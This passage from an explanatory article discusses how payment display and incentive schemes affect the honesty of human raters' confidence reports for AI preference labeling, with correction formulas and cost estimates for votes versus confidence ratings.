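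Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision. A developer who only wants to drop doubtful labels could find out whether a rater is at least 75 percent sure by letting her choose between $8 if her label is right and a lottery with a 75 percent chance of paying $8. If she is 90 percent sure, taking the lottery lowers her chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 74 percent instead of 90 would lower it by only 2.6 points. The simpler question therefore gives her a stronger reason to be honest, unless her confidence is close to the cutoff, but it can't supply a soft label.

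### Hiding how the bonus works

A bonus is unlikely to do much to encourage honesty if raters can't see how it depends on their reports. The Pittsburgh study can't show whether the prize made any difference, because it had no flat-fee group. In the exit survey, 72 percent of the students who saw no payment details said they understood how their pay would be calculated, although nobody had told them, compared with 80 percent of those given full information.

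Hiding the formula may also be unfair to raters. A student who earns about $20 in a single session loses little by not knowing it, but a rater may depend on her bonuses for part of her income. Even when the statement about honesty is true, some raters might prefer a safer pair of chances if they saw the numbers, and hiding the formula keeps them from choosing it.

An employer can disclose the rule without displaying it beside every answer. It could explain the rule in the opening instructions, keep the full formula on a page raters can open at any time, and report bonuses as a weekly total. In Pittsburgh, students who read a verbal description at the start gave false reports somewhat less often as the session went on, though that trend could be chance. Danz and colleagues suggest the incentives became less noticeable over time.

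This arrangement answers the fairness objection better than the incentive objection. If reports are accurate mainly because raters aren't thinking about the formula, the formula contributes little to that accuracy. An employer who is uncomfortable with that can pay a flat fee and ask for honest answers.

### Testing the payment display

A labeling team can find out how its own raters respond before it settles on a method.

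1. Give all raters the same explanation of the confidence scale and the same statement that honesty pays best.
2. Assign half of them at random to see the payment numbers on the answer screen. The others work under the same bonus but don't see the numbers.
3. Ask everyone about ten events with known probabilities, such as an urn that a computer picks with an 8 in 10 chance. Most of the probabilities should be well away from 50 percent.
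4. Compare how often each group misses the known probability by more than five points, and how far its reports move toward 50 percent.

In the Pittsburgh study, which had 60 people per group, 40.6 percent of reports missed by more than five points when people had full information, compared with 14.7 percent when they had none. These figures exclude events with a probability of 50 percent. With groups of that size and similarly varied answers, a team would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points. It would need about 160 raters per group to detect a 10-point difference equally reliably. Two groups of that size, at ten minutes per rater and $16 an hour, would cost about $850.

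Paying a third group a flat fee would show whether the bonus improves anything. Raters can copy a stated probability, so the test should also include some questions that take thought, such as how likely the red urn is after the computer draws a red ball.

The team could keep the random groups for the first week of real labeling. Even without correct answers to check against, the groups should be about equally confident on average, because labelers were randomly assigned to see the numbers or not. If the group that sees them reports 50 percent much more often, the display is probably the reason.

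### Reversing the pull toward 50 percent

If raters move a share a of the way from their belief to 50 percent, the developer can recover the belief by solving the shading formula for p:

p = (q − a/2) / (1 − a).

With the Pittsburgh estimate of 0.289 for a, the formula changes a report of 71.3 percent to 80 percent. It also divides every random error by 1 − a, so an error of 10 points becomes 14. A report of 90 percent becomes 106 percent, which isn't a valid probability. A soft label above 100 percent would break the training loss, because the model could lower the loss without limit by widening the score gap. The developer would have to cap such labels, which would introduce a new error.

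A single value of a also applies the same correction to every rater. If an honest rater reports 80 percent, the formula changes it to 92 percent, and the fitted score gap rises from 1.39 to 2.47.

In 2009, the economist Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed correcting each person's reports individually. They ask people to report probabilities that the experimenter already knows, estimate how each person's reports differ from the known values, and use that relationship to infer the person's beliefs from their other reports. If a rater reports 74 percent for events with an 80 percent chance, the employer treats her other reports of 74 percent as 80 percent. The method can correct a distortion of almost any shape, as long as different beliefs lead to different reports.

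Estimating *a* for one rater takes a fair number of questions. If her reports scatter by about 11 points, as reports did with the smaller payments in Armantier and Treich's dice experiment, an employer using events with probabilities of 20 and 80 percent would need about 14 answers from her to estimate *a* with a standard error of 0.1.

A bigger problem is that a rater may distort her reports about AI answers more than her reports about dice. In the same dice experiment, people distorted their reports more when the probabilities were harder to calculate. If the slopes measured there held across the scale, someone would report about 65 percent for a difficult event with an 80 percent chance, and a correction based on the simple events would raise that only to 70 percent.

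*Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) estimates the distortion without using known probabilities. In a laboratory experiment, 104 people saw a ball drawn from a hidden urn and estimated the chance that the urn was A. The alternative was urn B, which Zihlmann sometimes split into two identical urns. The split didn't change the chance of A, but the average estimate for A fell from 50.0 to 45.6 percent.

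Zihlmann attributes this to people leaning partly on an even split among the options, which gives A 50 percent with two urns and 33 percent with three. Reports moved by about a quarter as much as the even split did, and Zihlmann estimates a at 0.26. About 80 percent of the corrected reports were at least as close to the right answer as the originals. But the average error didn't fall significantly, probably because the correction made some accurate reports much worse.

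These participants saw no payment numbers and knew only that accurate reports would earn them the most. In *Online Appendices to Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) estimate *a* at only 0.03 for people who also saw no payment numbers but just had to report a probability they were given. Hiding the numbers may therefore leave much of the pull in place when raters have to form their own judgment.

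A developer could adapt Zihlmann's method by asking one group of raters for the chance that A is better and the chance that B is better, and another group for the chances that A is better, B is slightly better, or B is much better. Both groups should report the same chance for A. The developer would need to test this adaptation first, because the extra option might also make raters think more carefully about B.

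Raters may also have an outside stake in being right, and none of these corrections is designed to remove it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* proposes one extra choice that shows whether the stake pushed a report up or down. Suppose a Democrat has reported her candidate's chance of winning. The researcher then asks her to choose between two coin tosses. In the first, either she gets a prize and the campaign gets a donation, or neither gets anything. In the second, exactly one of them gets something.

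If she values the prize more when her candidate wins, she prefers the first toss, because it pays her when the donation has made a win more likely. The same preference would have led her to report too high a probability. If she chooses the second toss, her report was too low. Her choice doesn't show how large the error was, and it can't reveal misunderstanding. To use this test in labeling, an employer would need a way to make a rater more likely to be counted as right, such as accepting a match with either of two experts.

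### Why some answers can't be corrected

The inverse formula leaves a report of 50 percent at 50 percent, whatever the value of a. That is correct if the rater believed 50. But if she entered 50 as a safe answer, the formula can't recover whether she believed 60, 80 or 95. Because she chose A, her belief was probably above 50 percent, but we can't tell how far above.

On the harder Pittsburgh questions, answers of exactly 50 percent were four times as common in the group given full information as in the group given none. If the group without information shows how many people would have answered 50 anyway, about three-quarters of the 50s in the fully informed group came from people who believed something else. A developer can estimate that proportion but can't tell which of the 50s those are.

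The formula can also distort ratings that don't need correcting. Suppose 29 percent of raters enter 50 and the rest honestly report 80. Their average is 71.3 percent, the same as if everyone had shaded an honest 80 slightly toward 50. The formula corrects the average to 80, but it turns each honest 80 into 92 and leaves every 50 unchanged. This does little harm when a developer averages many ratings of each pair, but it is a serious problem for a filter that uses individual ratings.

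Danz and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tried to recover the gender gap in confidence from their competition study. They assumed that 22 percent of the students who saw the payment numbers had reported an even chance of each rank instead of their real beliefs. They replaced the 22 percent of reports closest to 25 percent with predictions based on each student's gender and performance, which they estimated from the other students' reports. They repeated this on 10,000 random resamples of the data.

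The gap in the reported chance of ranking first rose only from 3.8 to 6.0 points. Assuming that half the reports were distorted gave a gap of 4.4 points. Among the students who never saw the numbers, the gap was 14.8 points. The simple inverse, which divides the gap by 1 − a, wouldn't have helped much either. With a at 0.22, it gives 4.9 points, and a would have to be 0.74 to reach 14.8.

The researchers couldn't tell an honest report of 25 percent from a distorted one, and had little basis for guessing what someone who gave a distorted report actually believed. They think more sophisticated methods could do better but wouldn't solve these two problems. Chance may also account for part of the gap they were trying to close.

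Danz and colleagues had more success adding the estimated distortion to undistorted reports than removing it from distorted ones. When they added it, with a stronger pull on more extreme beliefs, the gap shrank from 14.8 to 7.6 points. A developer could similarly distort a set of ratings it trusts, retrain the reward model on them and check how much the model's scores change.

### More raters or more confidence ratings

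A developer could instead ignore confidence and collect more plain choices for each pair. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer answer A, and every rater knows this but reports 71.3 percent. At about 21 votes, the variance of the average vote, 0.16/21, equals the squared bias of the ratings, 0.087². With more votes, their average is more accurate than the average of any number of equally biased ratings. This assumes that the voters are a random sample of the population and choose honestly and independently.

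Each confidence rating in the table includes random scatter of 11 points. The last column assumes that the developer knows the exact value of *a* and applies the inverse formula without capping the results.

| Raters per pair | Typical error, plain votes | Typical error, shaded ratings | Typical error, corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 18 points | 10 points | 7 points |
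| 10 | 13 points | 9 points | 5 points |
| 21 | 9 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 9 points | 2 points |

With one rater, the correction slightly increases the error because it magnifies the scatter. With five or more, removing the shared bias matters more.

The figure of 21 votes depends heavily on the assumptions. At a true share of 70 percent, where the Pittsburgh students shaded much less, the same calculation gives about 240 votes. If raters knew less about what others prefer, and their ratings scattered by 30 points instead of 11, votes would become more accurate than shaded ratings after nine raters. The calculation also assumes that raters are estimating the population's preferences, which a rater isn't doing when she reports how sure she is of her own taste. Kaufmann and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because agreement among four raters improved their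 reward model more than stated preference strength did.

The main reason to collect confidence ratings is that they are cheap. In Burdea and Woon's study, workers paid a flat fee took about eight seconds to report how likely a factual statement was to be true. If a rater earns $16 an hour and completes 30 comparisons in that time, each additional vote costs about 53 cents, so 21 votes would cost about $11 per pair. A confidence rating from someone who has already read both answers would cost less than 4 cents if it also took eight seconds.

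A developer could combine the two by collecting 20 votes on each of 100 pairs, for about $1,070, and comparing the votes with other raters' confidence ratings on the same pairs. If A wins 65 percent of the votes on pairs where raters report 80 percent for A, the developer can use 0.65 as the soft label wherever else raters report 80 percent. This corrects for the combined effect of shading, overconfidence and unusual uses of the scale, using real comparisons instead of dice. It still can't distinguish between the different beliefs that lead raters to report 50 percent, and the developer would have to repeat it after changing the raters, the kind of question or the payment display.

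The developer could use the same 100 pairs to test whether response times add useful information. Kaufmann and colleagues already use response times as a sign of preference strength, and recording them takes almost no effort. Long answers take longer to read, so the developer would have to adjust for length before treating a slow choice as a doubtful one.
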